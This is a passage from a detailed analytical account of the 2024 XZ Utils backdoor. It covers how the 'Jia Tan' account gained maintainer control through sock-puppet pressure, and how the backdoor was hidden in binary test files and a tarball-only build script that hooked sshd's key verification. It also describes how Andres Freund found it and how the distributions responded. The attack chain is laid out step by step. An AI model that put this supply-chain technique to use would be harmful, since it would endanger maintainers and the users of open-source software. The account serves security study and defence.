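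On 21 June Ens used what Collin had said about his health to pressure him. He wrote that he was sorry to hear of it, but that Collin should be aware of his limits and that the community desired more. He suggested that Collin give up either the main version of XZ or the Java one. The next day Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan why he couldn't commit the patch himself. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was under way.

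Cox concludes that the pressure worked. It probably did help, but Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages arrived. He also told the list that he had long thought about finding a co-maintainer or handing over the projects completely. He said this was hard because a successor would need the skills, the time and a lasting interest in the work. Jia Tan seemed to have all three, so the complaints may have hurried Collin into a decision he was already considering. Collin could say more about this than anyone, but in his statement on the project's website (Tukaani, 2024), he describes his own article about the attack as unfinished.

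### What each new power allowed

Collin shared the project with Jia Tan gradually, in ways that would look ordinary in any project with two maintainers. Jia Tan joined the project's GitHub organization on 28 October 2022, which didn't in itself bring any special access. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan created the organization and so owned it, but they date its creation to 12 December, six weeks after the date Cox gives for Jia Tan joining it. On 30 November Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that forwarded to both of them, so Jia Tan also received private reports of security problems in XZ.

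Jia Tan had commit access by 30 December 2022 at the latest, when a batch of commits went straight into the repository. Jia Tan could now merge their own code without waiting for Collin to review it, although Collin still read much of it and often commented over chat. In May 2023, according to his review notes on Tukaani, a mistaken but harmless change got into the main branch because his comments came slightly too late, and Jia Tan had to reverse it.

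Jia Tan gained the power to publish releases in two steps, which many accounts treat as one. Jia Tan first signed the Git tag for version 5.4.2, which marks the commit that the release corresponds to. Collin says he made and signed that version's tarball himself, although Cox credits Jia Tan with building it in March 2023. Jia Tan then made the tarballs for 5.2.12 and for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and could decide what went into them without anyone's approval.

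Collin sometimes checked these tarballs anyway. Before version 5.4.5 was released, he noticed that its files had the wrong owners and permissions. He suspected that Jia Tan had run the standard packaging command instead of the project's own, but Jia Tan wouldn't admit it, though doing so would have been the easiest way to end the questions. Collin built the tarball on his own machine, found no other differences between the two, and let the release go ahead. That kind of comparison could have exposed the backdoor in a later release, but the project didn't require it.

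Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes important open-source projects and notifies their developers of any faults it finds. On 20 March 2023 Jia Tan also asked Google to make them the primary contact for XZ in place of Collin, who approved the request. This gave Jia Tan early warning of whatever the fuzzer found in XZ.

Being a listed contact also helped Jia Tan get changes into OSS-Fuzz. In July, Jia Tan requested that OSS-Fuzz stop testing XZ with a feature called ifunc, on which the backdoor would later depend. Lins and colleagues found that a bot had labelled the request "ready to merge" because it came from a listed contact who had contributed to the project's fuzzing setup before. Google's staff quickly approved it. Jonathan Metzman, a Google engineer, later explained that developers decide which parts of their software OSS-Fuzz tests. So although a second person approved the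 change, that person was mainly confirming that a maintainer had requested it.

Jia Tan gained control of XZ's website last, moving the home page to GitHub's hosting service on 19 January 2024 under an address that Collin had presumably set up for the purpose. Jia Tan no longer had to ask Collin before changing the instructions and download links that users saw.

Collin kept sole control of the main tukaani.org site and of a separate copy of the repository there, so he could remove Jia Tan and rebuild the project once he knew what had happened. But Jia Tan's title of maintainer had begun to matter in other projects too. On 20 March 2024 Collin sent the Linux kernel eleven patches, one of which listed himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of its XZ code. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant any harm by this. After the backdoor became public nine days later, Kees Cook asked the kernel's maintainers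 not to accept code from either of them until someone had worked out what was going on. Corbet (2024) pointed out in *xz* that the patches had already been in linux-next for a few days.

### Who was behind the accounts

The emails and commits are public, but the names on them are probably false. Jia Tan had contacted Richard Jones of Red Hat about getting the new version into Fedora. On the day of the disclosure, Jones (2024) wrote that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real people's names. Whoever used the Jansen account proposed using ifunc in June 2023, did nothing more in the project, and then asked Debian in March 2024 to adopt the backdoored version.

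The Intercept (2024) reported within days that the complaining users were relatively new to the project, and they looked like sock puppets, fake accounts run by one person or group to imitate independent support. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of their addresses had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked databases. Securelist adds that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens made similar spelling and grammar mistakes. According to Cox, the addresses from 2022 didn't appear on the XZ list again, but Ens did write there on 5 March 2024 to ask why the Java version was slow. That could have been an attempt to keep Collin busy just before the second backdoored release, although a real user might have asked the same question.

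Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if unconnected people with no other trace online had all pushed for what the attacker needed. The case for a connection is strongest for Jansen, who supplied a component of the attack and promoted the result.

Attempts to locate Jia Tan from the commits have been inconclusive. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted the commits' time zones and found 676 set to China's, ten to UTC+3 and four to UTC+2. The fourteen exceptions are weak evidence that Jia Tan was in eastern Europe and sometimes forgot to change the clock, because Finland, where Collin lives, uses both of those zones. Two days after the analysis, Colomar reported that some of the recent UTC+2 dates seemed to come from Jia Tan reprocessing Collin's own commits. Collin describes another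 supposedly suspicious commit as largely his own work, which Jia Tan had put in his name by agreement. The 676 commits don't show that Jia Tan was in China either, since anyone can set a computer to any time zone.

More than one person may have been behind the Jia Tan account. The malicious commits of February and March 2024 fell outside its usual working hours, which would fit either a second person or one person in a hurry. In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary in the issues that Jia Tan wrote on GitHub. They used a program to group the texts by style, and the texts separated most clearly into two groups. They tentatively conclude that two people may have shared the account. This is weak evidence, because such a program will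 also divide one person's writing into groups, and people write differently when reporting a bug than when arguing.

Securelist considers three explanations: a small team, one person with several accounts, or an honest maintainer manipulated in early 2024. The third would make the complaints of 2022 a coincidence. It also fits badly with the timeline, because Jansen supplied a necessary piece more than six months before the supposed manipulation began. A planned operation is much more likely, but the available evidence doesn't show how many people ran it.

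It is also not known who they worked for. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the attack fitted APT29, a hacking group that security researchers generally link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attacker's patience and secrecy suggest a state, but not which one, and a capable criminal group could have done the same work. The Nightly, an Australian news outlet, reported that a Chinese citizen had claimed responsibility in an online chat, but the claim doesn't seem to have convinced many people. In July 2026, FOSS Force (2026) still described the attacker's identity as unknown, and *Half a Second*, a book about the case (Mastronardi, 2026), argues that it may never come out.

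### Were the early patches any good?

After the attack, Collin reviewed each commit made since December 2022 and published his notes on the Tukaani website. He marked most of Jia Tan's commits "OK". He also found faults, including a memory leak in a test, a copying error that broke a check for one compiler, and additions he considered useless but had accepted because Jia Tan kept insisting. One small fix went in only after Collin gave permission, but it still broke something else that nobody repaired for ten months. Linux developers had found many similar mistakes by well-meaning contributors when they re-read the University of Minnesota's patches.

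Collin was checking work that he had often helped to write or approve, so he might have missed the same thing twice. But he now had reason to be suspicious, and many other people were examining the same code. He found malicious files in eight commits, all from 2024. Colomar's figures imply about 690 commits in Jia Tan's name, some of them copies of the same change on older branches, so perhaps one or two in a hundred were malicious. Collin also checked the tarballs Jia Tan had made before version 5.6.0 and found nothing malicious.

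Jia Tan's one doubtful change from the early period was a November 2021 patch to a different project, libarchive, a library for reading archive files. The patch replaced a function for printing text safely with the ordinary, less secure one, and a reviewer approved it. A beginner could easily have made the same change. Lins and colleagues call it the first suspicious commit but say it is uncertain whether it was related to the XZ attack.

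Przymus and Durieux measured Jia Tan's contributions and found more documentation and translation than code. They regard this as an easy way to build credibility without attracting much scrutiny. It is also the work an overloaded maintainer most wants to hand off. They concede that an enthusiastic, skilled newcomer would have looked much the same. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code and, in their judgment, did a reasonable job even when the code was complicated.

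In 2022, a reviewer could have correctly concluded that Jia Tan was competent, accepted correction and kept contributing. But an honest volunteer and a patient attacker would both have sent good patches, so the patches couldn't help Collin tell which one he was dealing with. They did rule out an attacker unwilling to put in much work.

In the comments on an LWN article by Corbet, one reader argued that careful vetting would have caught this contributor in well under two and a half years, citing the sock puppets, the mysterious test files, and commit messages that didn't match the commits. But the test files that carried the backdoor date from 2024, when Jia Tan could already merge changes alone. Before the promotion, the main warning sign was the pressure on the mailing list.

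Collin could have looked up Kumar and Ens and found nothing, but that might not have set them apart from other newcomers. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new people on the list in that period, in addition to 29 earlier ones, and most of the eight never came back. Open-source maintainers routinely get complaints from strangers who then leave. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* describes the affair as a systems problem for which Collin is not to blame. Apart from carrying on alone, it is hard to see what he should have done differently with the information he had.

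The first commit that Collin now considers preparation for the backdoor dates from January 2024, about a year after Jia Tan gained commit access.

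## XZ Utils: how the backdoor was put together

The XZ backdoor had three main parts. An optimization that Collin merged in June 2023 let code in liblzma run while a program was still starting up. Binary files that Jia Tan committed as test data in early 2024 contained the payload. A few altered lines in a build script, which Jia Tan put only in the release tarballs, moved the payload from the test files into the finished library. The backdoor needed all three parts to work, so neither any single commit nor the repository as a whole contained a working version.

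### An optimization that ran code early

XZ uses a checksum called CRC to detect damaged data. Some processors have instructions that compute it faster, so liblzma contains a fast version and a generic version of the CRC code and needs a way to select one. On 22 June 2023 Collin merged two patches from the Hans Jansen account that did this with ifunc (GNU indirect function). A library that uses ifunc supplies a small function called a resolver, which selects the version to use, normally while the program is loading. Collin reworked the last commit in the series, and Jia Tan merged it.

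A reviewer could read every line of this code, and it did what Jansen had said it would. The best objection would have been that XZ hardly needed it. Collin removed ifunc after the attack. *Compare commits* (2024), a mirror of the project's commit log, records his explanation that the feature took quite a bit of extra code and made no difference to normal compression. He emphasized he wasn't removing it for security reasons.

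On Fedora's developer mailing list in 2024, one developer thought ifunc looked so out of place in XZ that it seemed to be there only for the attack. Another replied that using it was suspicious in hindsight but normal for a project that needs fast code on different processors. The second view is fairer to Collin, who had no attack to connect ifunc with in 2023.

The attacker needed ifunc because its resolvers run while sshd's table of function addresses is still writable. sshd uses this table to find library functions, so anyone who can change it can make sshd run different code. To prevent tampering, distributions often build sshd to fill in the whole table at start-up and then make it read-only. Resolvers must run before that because the addresses they return go into such tables. A malicious resolver in liblzma could therefore alter sshd's table, and the protection helped the attacker by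 guaranteeing that the resolver would run early.

Developers of the GNU C library, which provides ifunc on Linux, later discussed preventing this use of it. One of them proposed replacing resolvers with a list of hardware requirements, so that libraries couldn't run their own code when ifunc selects a function.

On 7 July 2023 Jia Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz to build XZ without ifunc, saying that ifunc didn't work with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors in a running program. This was plausible, because AddressSanitizer adds its own code to a program, and a different tool that does the same later turned out to crash ifunc resolvers due to a compiler bug. In his research!rsc timeline, Cox accepts that the request may have been innocuous on its own.

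The fuzzer could hardly have found the backdoor even without the request, because the backdoor installed itself only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package (RPM is the format Fedora uses), and a fuzzing build is neither. At most, the request kept OSS-Fuzz from reporting faults in the ifunc code. Such reports might have made Collin reconsider the feature. In the same month, Jia Tan's account filed an issue with LLVM, a compiler project, about a warning for certain code containing ifuncs. According to an entry in Google's issue tracker, a developer checked LLVM after the attack and found no commits from the account.

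### Test files that nobody could read

XZ had a directory full of damaged and unusual test files long before Jia Tan arrived. According to its README, people had made many of the files by hand, byte by byte, so there was no better source code for them than the files themselves. For a reviewer, a new binary file there with no program to generate it was therefore normal.

On 22 January 2024 Jia Tan added two test files for a feature, written mostly by Collin, that compresses programs for RISC-V processors. Jia Tan promised in the commit message, which oogali reproduces in *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests*, that the files would exercise 100% of the feature's code. The files did test the feature, but Collin said later that their useful content would have fitted into much smaller files. The next day Jia Tan replaced both files, giving a smaller compression setting as the reason. Collin recalls in his review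 notes on Tukaani that he had mentioned this setting himself, and he thinks it gave Jia Tan a good excuse to update something in the backdoor.

It isn't clear what the RISC-V files contributed. The scripts that analysts later extracted take the payload from two other files, which Jia Tan added on 23 February in a commit titled "Tests: Add a few test files." On the oss-security mailing list, Rein Fernhout (2024) matched three more test files to the same commit, and these seem to have been ordinary test data.

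One of the two malicious files had a name that marked it as corrupt. Jia Tan's README entry said that it had three sections, of which the first and third were valid and the middle one had damaged data. Anyone who tested the file would have found that it matched this description. But the damage was reversible. Jia Tan had swapped certain byte values, and swapping them back turned the middle section into a script.

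Andres Freund, the developer who discovered the backdoor, wrote in his report that version 5.6.0 didn't use these files for any tests. Collin's notes suggest that it did, because the test program automatically tests every file in the directory that matches a pattern. Collin knows that program better than Freund does, and if he is right, CI would have processed the malicious files and passed them.

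### The lines that only the tarball contained

The test files did nothing until they were unpacked, and Jia Tan kept the code that unpacked them out of the repository. Jia Tan instead added it to a copy of build-to-host.m4 and put that copy in the tarballs of versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, published on 24 February and 9 March 2024. The original file comes from Gnulib, a collection of code that many GNU projects share, and is one of the support files that a tool uses to generate XZ's build script.

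Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, noted that the altered line he found was missing from the "source code" downloads on the same GitHub release pages. GitHub apparently generates those downloads from the repository. The release page for version 5.6.0 therefore offered both a download with the trigger and one without it.

A comparison of the tarball with the repository would have shown that build-to-host.m4 was only in the tarball, which was normal for several such files. Earlier in February, Jia Tan had committed a change that made Git ignore this file, and Collin still considers that commit correct. To find the problem, an inspector had to compare the file with Gnulib's original.

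Even then, the changes were easy to miss. *The xz attack shell script* (2024), Cox's analysis of the unpacking code, calls them fairly plausible. The altered copy had a higher version number and a few dozen extra lines, in a programming style that is hard to read even in ordinary code. Some of these lines had comments about converting file names or searching for standard definitions, which are tasks such a file normally performs.

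### From the test files to the library

The backdoor used both steps of compiling XZ from a tarball. First, a script called configure examines the machine and writes a list of instructions called a Makefile. Then a program called make carries out those instructions.

During configure, the altered lines searched the source files for a short marker that occurred only in the "corrupt" test file. They reversed the swapped bytes in that file, decompressed the result with the xz program already installed on the machine, and ran the small script this produced. That script extracted a much longer one from the second test file by skipping filler at regular intervals and unscrambling the rest. These steps are stages 0 to 2 in an analysis posted to Openwall (2024), a security site.

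According to Freund, the long script first checked its build environment and continued only on Linux machines with 64-bit PC processors, with particular compiling tools, and during a Debian or RPM package build. He thought the last condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. It also meant that a developer who compiled the tarball by hand would get a clean library. The script also checked that ifunc was enabled, because the backdoor could not start without a resolver.

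If every check passed, the script inserted lines at scattered points in the Makefile. The lines imitated the names of ordinary settings, though Cox points out that they looked wrong on close inspection. One setting whose name suggested a directory held the name of a file.

During the second step, these lines ran the long script again. This time the script decrypted the payload, a compiled file of about 88 kilobytes. It then made an edited copy of the source code for one of the CRC functions. In the copy, the resolver called a payload function whose name differed by one underscore from that of the standard function for identifying a processor. The script passed the copy straight to the compiler, combined the result with the payload, and replaced the clean compiled file with the combined one. It then deleted its backups. The script never changed the CRC source file on disk, so a person who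 read that file before or after the build would have found nothing wrong.

The attacker had to adapt the backdoor to Collin's legitimate changes to the same code. On 11 January 2024 Collin renamed one of the CRC files, and the script in the released versions checks for the new name. Cox suspects the renaming broke a version of the backdoor already in development.

### From the library to the login

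When sshd started on an affected machine, the system loaded liblzma and called its resolvers, one of which now called the payload. Freund found that the payload first checked that the program was sshd running from its usual location and that nobody seemed to be debugging it. If anything looked unusual, the resolver picked a CRC function and did nothing else.

Otherwise, the payload looked for the table entry for RSA_public_decrypt, a cryptography library function that sshd uses to verify a user's key during login. The program loader connected liblzma's functions before sshd's, so the entry wasn't ready yet. The payload therefore attached itself to a monitoring feature of the loader, which notified it as each function was connected. When the loader reached RSA_public_decrypt, the payload replaced the function's address with that of its own code and detached itself. The loader then made the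 table read-only, with the attacker's address in it.

From then on, sshd ran the attacker's code whenever someone tried to log in with this type of key. For ordinary users, the code apparently passed the request on to the real function, so logins still worked. But it also checked each visitor's key, and if the key was the attacker's, it ran a command hidden in the login attempt. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* describes this as the apparent goal of the attack. Przymus and Durieux add that the attacker could also log in with any password. Both methods required a private key, so other criminals couldn't have used the backdoor even if they had known about it.

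### A stray full stop

On 26 February 2024, two days after the first backdoored release, Jia Tan broke a different security feature with one character. Landlock is a part of Linux that lets a program give up access to files it doesn't need, which limits the damage if someone takes control of the program. XZ's build files checked for Landlock by looking for a particular system file. Jia Tan pointed out that a machine could have this file and still lack the necessary functions, and replaced the check with one that tried to compile a short test program.

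The test program for the Landlock sandbox had a full stop on a line of its own, where a reader would expect a blank line. The program could never compile, so the build always treated Landlock as missing. Someone on GitHub noticed the problem, and sjw (2024) then posted the diff to oss-security, noting that the build wouldn't report a failure unless the user had explicitly requested the sandbox.

This was the only harmful change that a reviewer could have caught by reading the diff. Collin had discussed the check and knew it needed fixing, which probably made him less likely to look for a new fault in the fix. Testing would have been more reliable than reading, because anyone who ran the new check on a machine with Landlock would have seen it fail to detect Landlock.

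Collin evidently committed the faulty change to the version 5.6 branch himself, as part of a batch he copied over. Several unrelated commits by different authors on that branch have exactly the same time on 28 February, in Finland's time zone. Cox wondered whether Jia Tan had forged Collin's name as the committer, but Collin's own review found no sign of forged committers.

Both sjw and Collin found the typo in the files for CMake, an alternative build system, although Cox's timeline puts it in the configure script. The typo was only in version 5.6.1, and sjw knew of no distribution that compiled XZ with CMake, so it probably affected very few people. The sandbox it disabled protected only the xz command and not liblzma, so the typo can't have helped the attack on sshd. Perhaps Jia Tan was preparing a second attack, but nobody has found one.

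A stray full stop could also be an accident, and the diff alone doesn't show which it was. By 30 March, Collin had no doubt that it was deliberate. He called the check "sabotaged" in the title of his correction, which Loganaden Velvindron (2024) quoted on oss-security the next day.

### The "fixes" of March 2024

The backdoor in version 5.6.0 had a bug. On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that detects memory misuse in running programs, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions. The errors pointed to the payload's function. Freund attributed them to the compiler arranging a region of memory differently from the way the payload required.

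The ifunc code also had real bugs, which gave the backdoor some cover. Gentoo users had reported crashes since 24 February, although Gentoo's sshd didn't load liblzma. On 5 March Jia Tan committed two fixes, using work by Sam James. Freund listed these among the attempts to work around the backdoor's problems, but Cox and Collin both consider them genuine fixes, and the Gentoo crashes support that view. By the time the Valgrind errors needed an explanation, developers were used to hearing that ifunc had compatibility problems with compilers.

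On 9 March, Jia Tan wrote in another commit message that Valgrind falsely reported an error with certain compiler options because the compiler left out some instructions in the resolver. The diff instructed the compiler to keep them. A reviewer could have followed this reasoning, looked up the Red Hat bug report cited in the message, and reasonably approved the change.

Developers could have tested the explanation by compiling the repository version. The payload caused the Valgrind errors, and only the tarball could install the payload, so a build from the repository should have shown no errors even before the "fix". That result would have been hard to reconcile with a compiler problem in the committed code.

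The real repair came 58 minutes later, when Jia Tan replaced the two malicious test files. Jia Tan wrote in the commit message that the originals had depended on random numbers from a local machine, and that the new ones used a constant seed (a fixed starting number) so that people could reproduce them in future. Programmers generally approve of reproducibility, but the message included neither the seed nor the program that had made the files, so nobody else could reproduce them. A reviewer could have asked for both on those grounds alone, without suspecting a backdoor.

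Between these two commits, Jia Tan made three more that Collin later removed with the backdoor. Jia Tan described one as fixing typos in the CRC code. Another replaced the RISC-V files again, and the third added a test for the "corrupt" file, which gave the file a more obvious purpose. Version 5.6.1 followed within an hour and a half.

The new version would also have made future updates less conspicuous. Its script searched the test directory for additional scripts between special markers, and Fernhout confirmed that no file contained those markers yet. To update the backdoor again, Jia Tan could have added a new test file instead of inventing another reason to replace old ones.

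### The changes one by one

By 2024 Jia Tan no longer needed approval to commit or publish. The table lists the changes in order, and an asterisk marks the eight commits that Collin reverted to remove the backdoor.

| Date | Change | Author and approver | Stated reason | What a reviewer could see | What it did in the whole | Harmful alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | Add ifunc | Hans Jansen and Collin; merged by Collin and Jia Tan | Faster checksums | All of the code | Let liblzma run code before sshd's table became read-only | No, only in combination |
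| 7 July 2023 | Turn off ifunc in OSS-Fuzz | Jia Tan; Google staff | Conflict with AddressSanitizer | The changed setting | Kept the fuzzer away from the ifunc code | No, only in combination |
| 22 January 2024 | Add two RISC-V test files* | Jia Tan; no approval needed | Full test coverage | Two binary files, larger than necessary | Prepared for the backdoor; exact role unclear | No, only in combination |
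| 23 January | Replace the RISC-V files* | Jia Tan; no approval needed | Smaller compression setting | Binary files had changed | Probably updated hidden code | No, only in combination |
| February | Ignore build-to-host.m4 | Jia Tan; no approval needed | Routine housekeeping | A file name on a list | Kept Git from listing the file that would hold the trigger | No, and correct in itself |
| 23 February | Add test files, including the two malicious ones* | Jia Tan; no approval needed | More tests | New binary files and their descriptions | Stored the scripts and the payload | No, only in combination |
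| 24 February | Alter build-to-host.m4 in the 5.6.0 tarball | Jia Tan; no approval needed | None given | Nothing, as **it never appeared in a repository diff** | Unpacked the payload during compilation | No, only in combination |
| 26 February | Change the Landlock check | Jia Tan; Collin copied it to the 5.6 branch | More accurate detection | The whole fault, a stray full stop | No known role in the attack on sshd | **Yes**, in CMake builds |
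| 9 March | "Fix" the Valgrind error* | Jia Tan; no approval needed | False alarm due to the compiler | A readable change and a plausible argument | Drew attention away from the payload | No, only in combination |
| 9 March | Fix typos in the CRC code* | Jia Tan; no approval needed | Typos | The edited source code | Exact role unclear | No, only in combination |
| 9 March | Replace the RISC-V files again* | Jia Tan; no approval needed | Better test coverage | Binary files had changed | Exact role unclear | No, only in combination |
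| 9 March | Add a test for the "corrupt" file* | Jia Tan; no approval needed | Test an option of xz | A working test | Gave a malicious file a visible purpose | No, only in combination |
| 9 March | Replace the two malicious files* | Jia Tan; no approval needed | Reproducibility | Binary files had changed, with no seed or generator | Installed a corrected payload | No, only in combination |
| 9 March | Alter build-to-host.m4 in the 5.6.1 tarball | Jia Tan; no approval needed | None given | Nothing, as **it never appeared in a repository diff** | Unpacked the corrected payload | No, only in combination |

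Only one change was harmful by itself, and it had no known part in the backdoor. Even the altered build script would have done nothing without the "corrupt" test file, because it would have found no marker.

### Eight commits, and two common mistakes

Przymus and Durieux report that "only eight commits contained malicious code" and place them in the last of five phases, which began on 22 January 2024. They sort all the lines Jia Tan changed over the years into code, documentation, tests and translations, but don't list the eight commits or classify them individually. They describe the expansion of the tests as a way to hide malicious payloads.

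Collin's removal commit of 9 April 2024 lists eight commits. Five of them added or replaced binary test files, one added a test, and two edited source code. "Contained malicious code" is a little loose as a description of all eight, because the test for the "corrupt" file would be legitimate if the file were harmless. The eight are better understood as the commits Collin had to undo to get the backdoor out of the repository. They don't include the Landlock sabotage, which he had already corrected separately, or the ifunc patches, which Przymus and Durieux think may have been genuine. They also leave out the altered build script, which was never committed.

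The backdoor's trigger was in the tarballs but not in the public repository, so a distribution that compiled the repository version would have got a clean library. Arch Linux switched to compiling from the repository on 28 March.

Freund found most of the malicious code in test files committed to the repository. These files had been public for five weeks, in a form that no reviewer could read. His finding had already ruled out the conclusion, drawn by others, that the repository was clean and the attacker only tampered with a release, as in the ProFTPD and vsFTPd break-ins.

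Collin considered rewriting the repository's history to erase the eight commits. He wrote on Tukaani that the main benefit would have been to stop antivirus programs from flagging the files. He decided against it, so the payload remains in the history but does nothing without the missing trigger.

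## XZ Utils: how the backdoor was found

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the XZ backdoor in late March 2024 after noticing processor use on a computer that should have been idle. Version 5.6.0 had been out for a month and was in the test branches of several Linux distributions. Fedora's developers had already seen errors caused by the backdoor but had accepted Jia Tan's false explanation for them.

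### How far the two releases spread

Most large distributions have a test branch, which gets new software quickly, and a stable branch, which changes little and runs on most servers. According to Cox's timeline on research!rsc, Debian added version 5.6.0 to its unstable branch on 26 February, two days after the release. On 5 March, 5.6.0 reached Debian's testing branch, which eventually becomes the next stable version.

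On 27 February Jia Tan began emailing Richard Jones of Red Hat to get the new version into Fedora 40, which was due in April. A week later, Jones (2024) told other Fedora developers that he had added it at the author's request because it was "supposed to be a safe change". Developers often ask distributions to take their latest version, so the request was not suspicious in itself.

More accounts pressed Linux distributions to adopt version 5.6.1. On 25 March Hans Jansen, the account that had supplied the ifunc code, asked Debian to update. Messages from several other addresses with no trace elsewhere online supported the request, and Debian updated two days later. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to copy the new version from Debian. Ubuntu was about to publish the beta of 24.04, a release it would support for years.

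| Distribution and branch | Bad versions it took | Could the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable and testing | 5.6.0 from 26 February (testing from 5 March), 5.6.1 from 27 March | Yes |
| Fedora Rawhide, the development branch | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 from 9 March | Yes, except in a build of 5.6.0 from 4 March |
| Fedora 40 before its release, test updates | 5.6.0 | Yes, for about a week until early March |
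| Arch Linux and Gentoo | 5.6.0; Arch also took 5.6.1 | No, because they don't build Debian or RPM packages and their sshd doesn't load liblzma |
| Debian stable, Fedora 38 and 39, Red Hat Enterprise Linux | None | No |

Linux Compatible also lists a security notice from Kali, a distribution for security testers that draws on Debian testing.

Red Hat first announced that Fedora 40 builds had not been shown to be compromised, but on the day of the disclosure Jones (2024) listed seven vulnerable builds, including two for Fedora 40. Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024) explained that Fedora turns on test updates by default before a release, so people trying out Fedora 40 could have received the backdoor without turning on those updates themselves. The backdoor never reached Fedora 40's stable repositories.

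### Warnings that led elsewhere

The first crashes after the release came from a compiler bug. Sam James, posting as sjames (2024), reported in *xz-utils segfaults when built with -fprofile-generate* on 26 February that XZ crashed on Gentoo when compiled with an option that adds code to record how a program runs. The added code needed a facility that isn't ready when an ifunc resolver runs. Jia Tan helped reduce the problem to a short test program, and James thanked them. After the backdoor was disclosed, someone suggested that it had caused the crashes, but a compiler developer replied that the two were unrelated. The compiler's developers fixed the bug in April. A thorough investigation of these crashes would therefore have led to the compiler bug rather than the backdoor.

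The Valgrind errors on Fedora came from the backdoor. On 4 March, Scott (2024) reported in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* that about 130 of roughly 1,000 tests for the monitoring program Performance Co-Pilot had begun to fail. He suspected the new liblzma. Jones ran some of XZ's own tests under Valgrind and found no errors, but by that afternoon he could produce 112 errors with a program that only loaded the library.

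The errors seemed to involve ifunc, so Jones compiled XZ without it. This stopped the errors and also, unknown to him, disabled the backdoor. On 9 March he identified Jia Tan's misleading commit as the proper fix, and two hours later Fedora released 5.6.1 to Rawhide users with ifunc turned on again and the backdoor working. Fedora 40 kept ifunc turned off because its developers had stopped accepting ordinary changes before the beta.

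Mark Wielaard, who read the commit after the disclosure, doubted that he would have recognized it as suspicious. In hindsight he saw no real reason for the error to appear only under Valgrind. But Valgrind can mishandle ifunc, so blaming it wasn't unreasonable. Jones had reproduced the fault, worked around it and taken the repair from the person who was supposed to know the code best, as a careful packager normally does.

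### A busy processor on an idle machine

Freund also nearly missed the backdoor when he first encountered it. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he recalls that his automated PostgreSQL tests started to fail under Valgrind around 27 February. He looked into it but ran out of time, so he set the tests to ignore the error, hoping a new version would fix it.

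About a month later, he was checking whether a colleague's patch slowed PostgreSQL down. In an interview on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024), he put the difference at 1 or 2%, so small that he needed the machine to be otherwise idle to measure it. His results varied too much, so he checked what was running and saw sshd processes using a surprising amount of processor time. Automated programs on the internet were trying to log in, as they constantly do on any public machine. Their attempts were failing immediately because the user names were wrong, so they should have used almost no processor time.

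Freund ran a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, and found that sshd was spending much of its time in liblzma, which a login should not need. The profiler also couldn't identify most of the functions, although he had installed the information it needed. He then remembered the Valgrind error from February and used his saved command history to help recover what he had looked at.

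Freund says he noticed the processor use first and measured the login delay later. Many accounts say he first noticed his logins taking half a second too long, which he calls a myth. In his post to the oss-security list, he gives 0.299 seconds for a failed login without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it.

He used the delay to test whether the backdoor was active. Even asking sshd to print its help text took about half a second when it was active, and about a hundredth of a second when it wasn't. He could check this without attaching a debugger, which the backdoor tried to detect.

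He needed such a test because the problem kept disappearing. It disappeared when he started sshd by hand, and when he compiled the source code GitHub generates from the repository, because that code lacked the trigger. Even when he rebuilt the Debian package, the backdoor was only sometimes there. Several times he thought he had found an innocent explanation, but then something else looked odd.

One of the clearest signs was that the build compiled the same file more than once and replaced the result with one about 50 kilobytes larger. Compilers normally produce the same output from the same input, so Freund now knew something was badly wrong. He still thought the problem was in Debian, and that either its package maintainer had added malicious code or somebody had broken into the maintainer's system.

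Freund eventually found the altered build script in XZ's own tarball, followed it to the test files, and saw that Jia Tan had committed them. He considered that an intruder might have taken over Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because the activity had lasted several weeks and Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes with other developers during that time.

Freund used a processor feature that records the exact path a program takes through its code, and compared runs with the backdoor active and inactive. This showed that sshd was running the attacker's code while checking a login key. That was enough to justify a warning, and Freund, who is not a security researcher, didn't try to work out everything the payload did.

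### Two days of secrecy

People who find a security flaw normally tell the project first. Freund couldn't do this because Jia Tan received XZ's security reports. Freund feared that a warning would prompt the attacker to break into as many vulnerable machines as possible while there was still time.

Red Hat says Freund wrote to Debian's security team on Wednesday, 27 March. Cox gives 28 March, but he combines this message with a later one to a private mailing list for distributions, which may explain the difference. Debian told Red Hat, and Red Hat brought in CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to reach companies that weren't on the private list. 48 organizations took part. Red Hat also looked up the payload's fingerprint on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs, and found no record of it.

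Debian went back to an older version of XZ on 28 March. Fedora did the same in Rawhide on 29 March, half an hour before Freund made his findings public.

Some people told Freund that two days was too long to keep the backdoor secret, though that is a short time for a serious security problem. He thinks researchers can justify a longer delay for an accidental flaw that nobody is exploiting. In this case, an attacker already knew how to get in, and users could protect themselves by installing an older version. He still wanted the distributions to have that version ready before he posted, because he didn't yet know that the backdoor required the attacker's private key. As far as he knew, other criminals could start using it as soon as they read his post.

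The distributions then had to consider whether an attacker had used the backdoor on their own machines. Debian stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build computers from the stable version. Ubuntu delayed the 24.04 beta by a week and rebuilt all of its packages. Red Hat reinstalled every company machine that had run an affected version of Fedora. It reported no evidence of further tampering on affected systems.

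### The change to systemd

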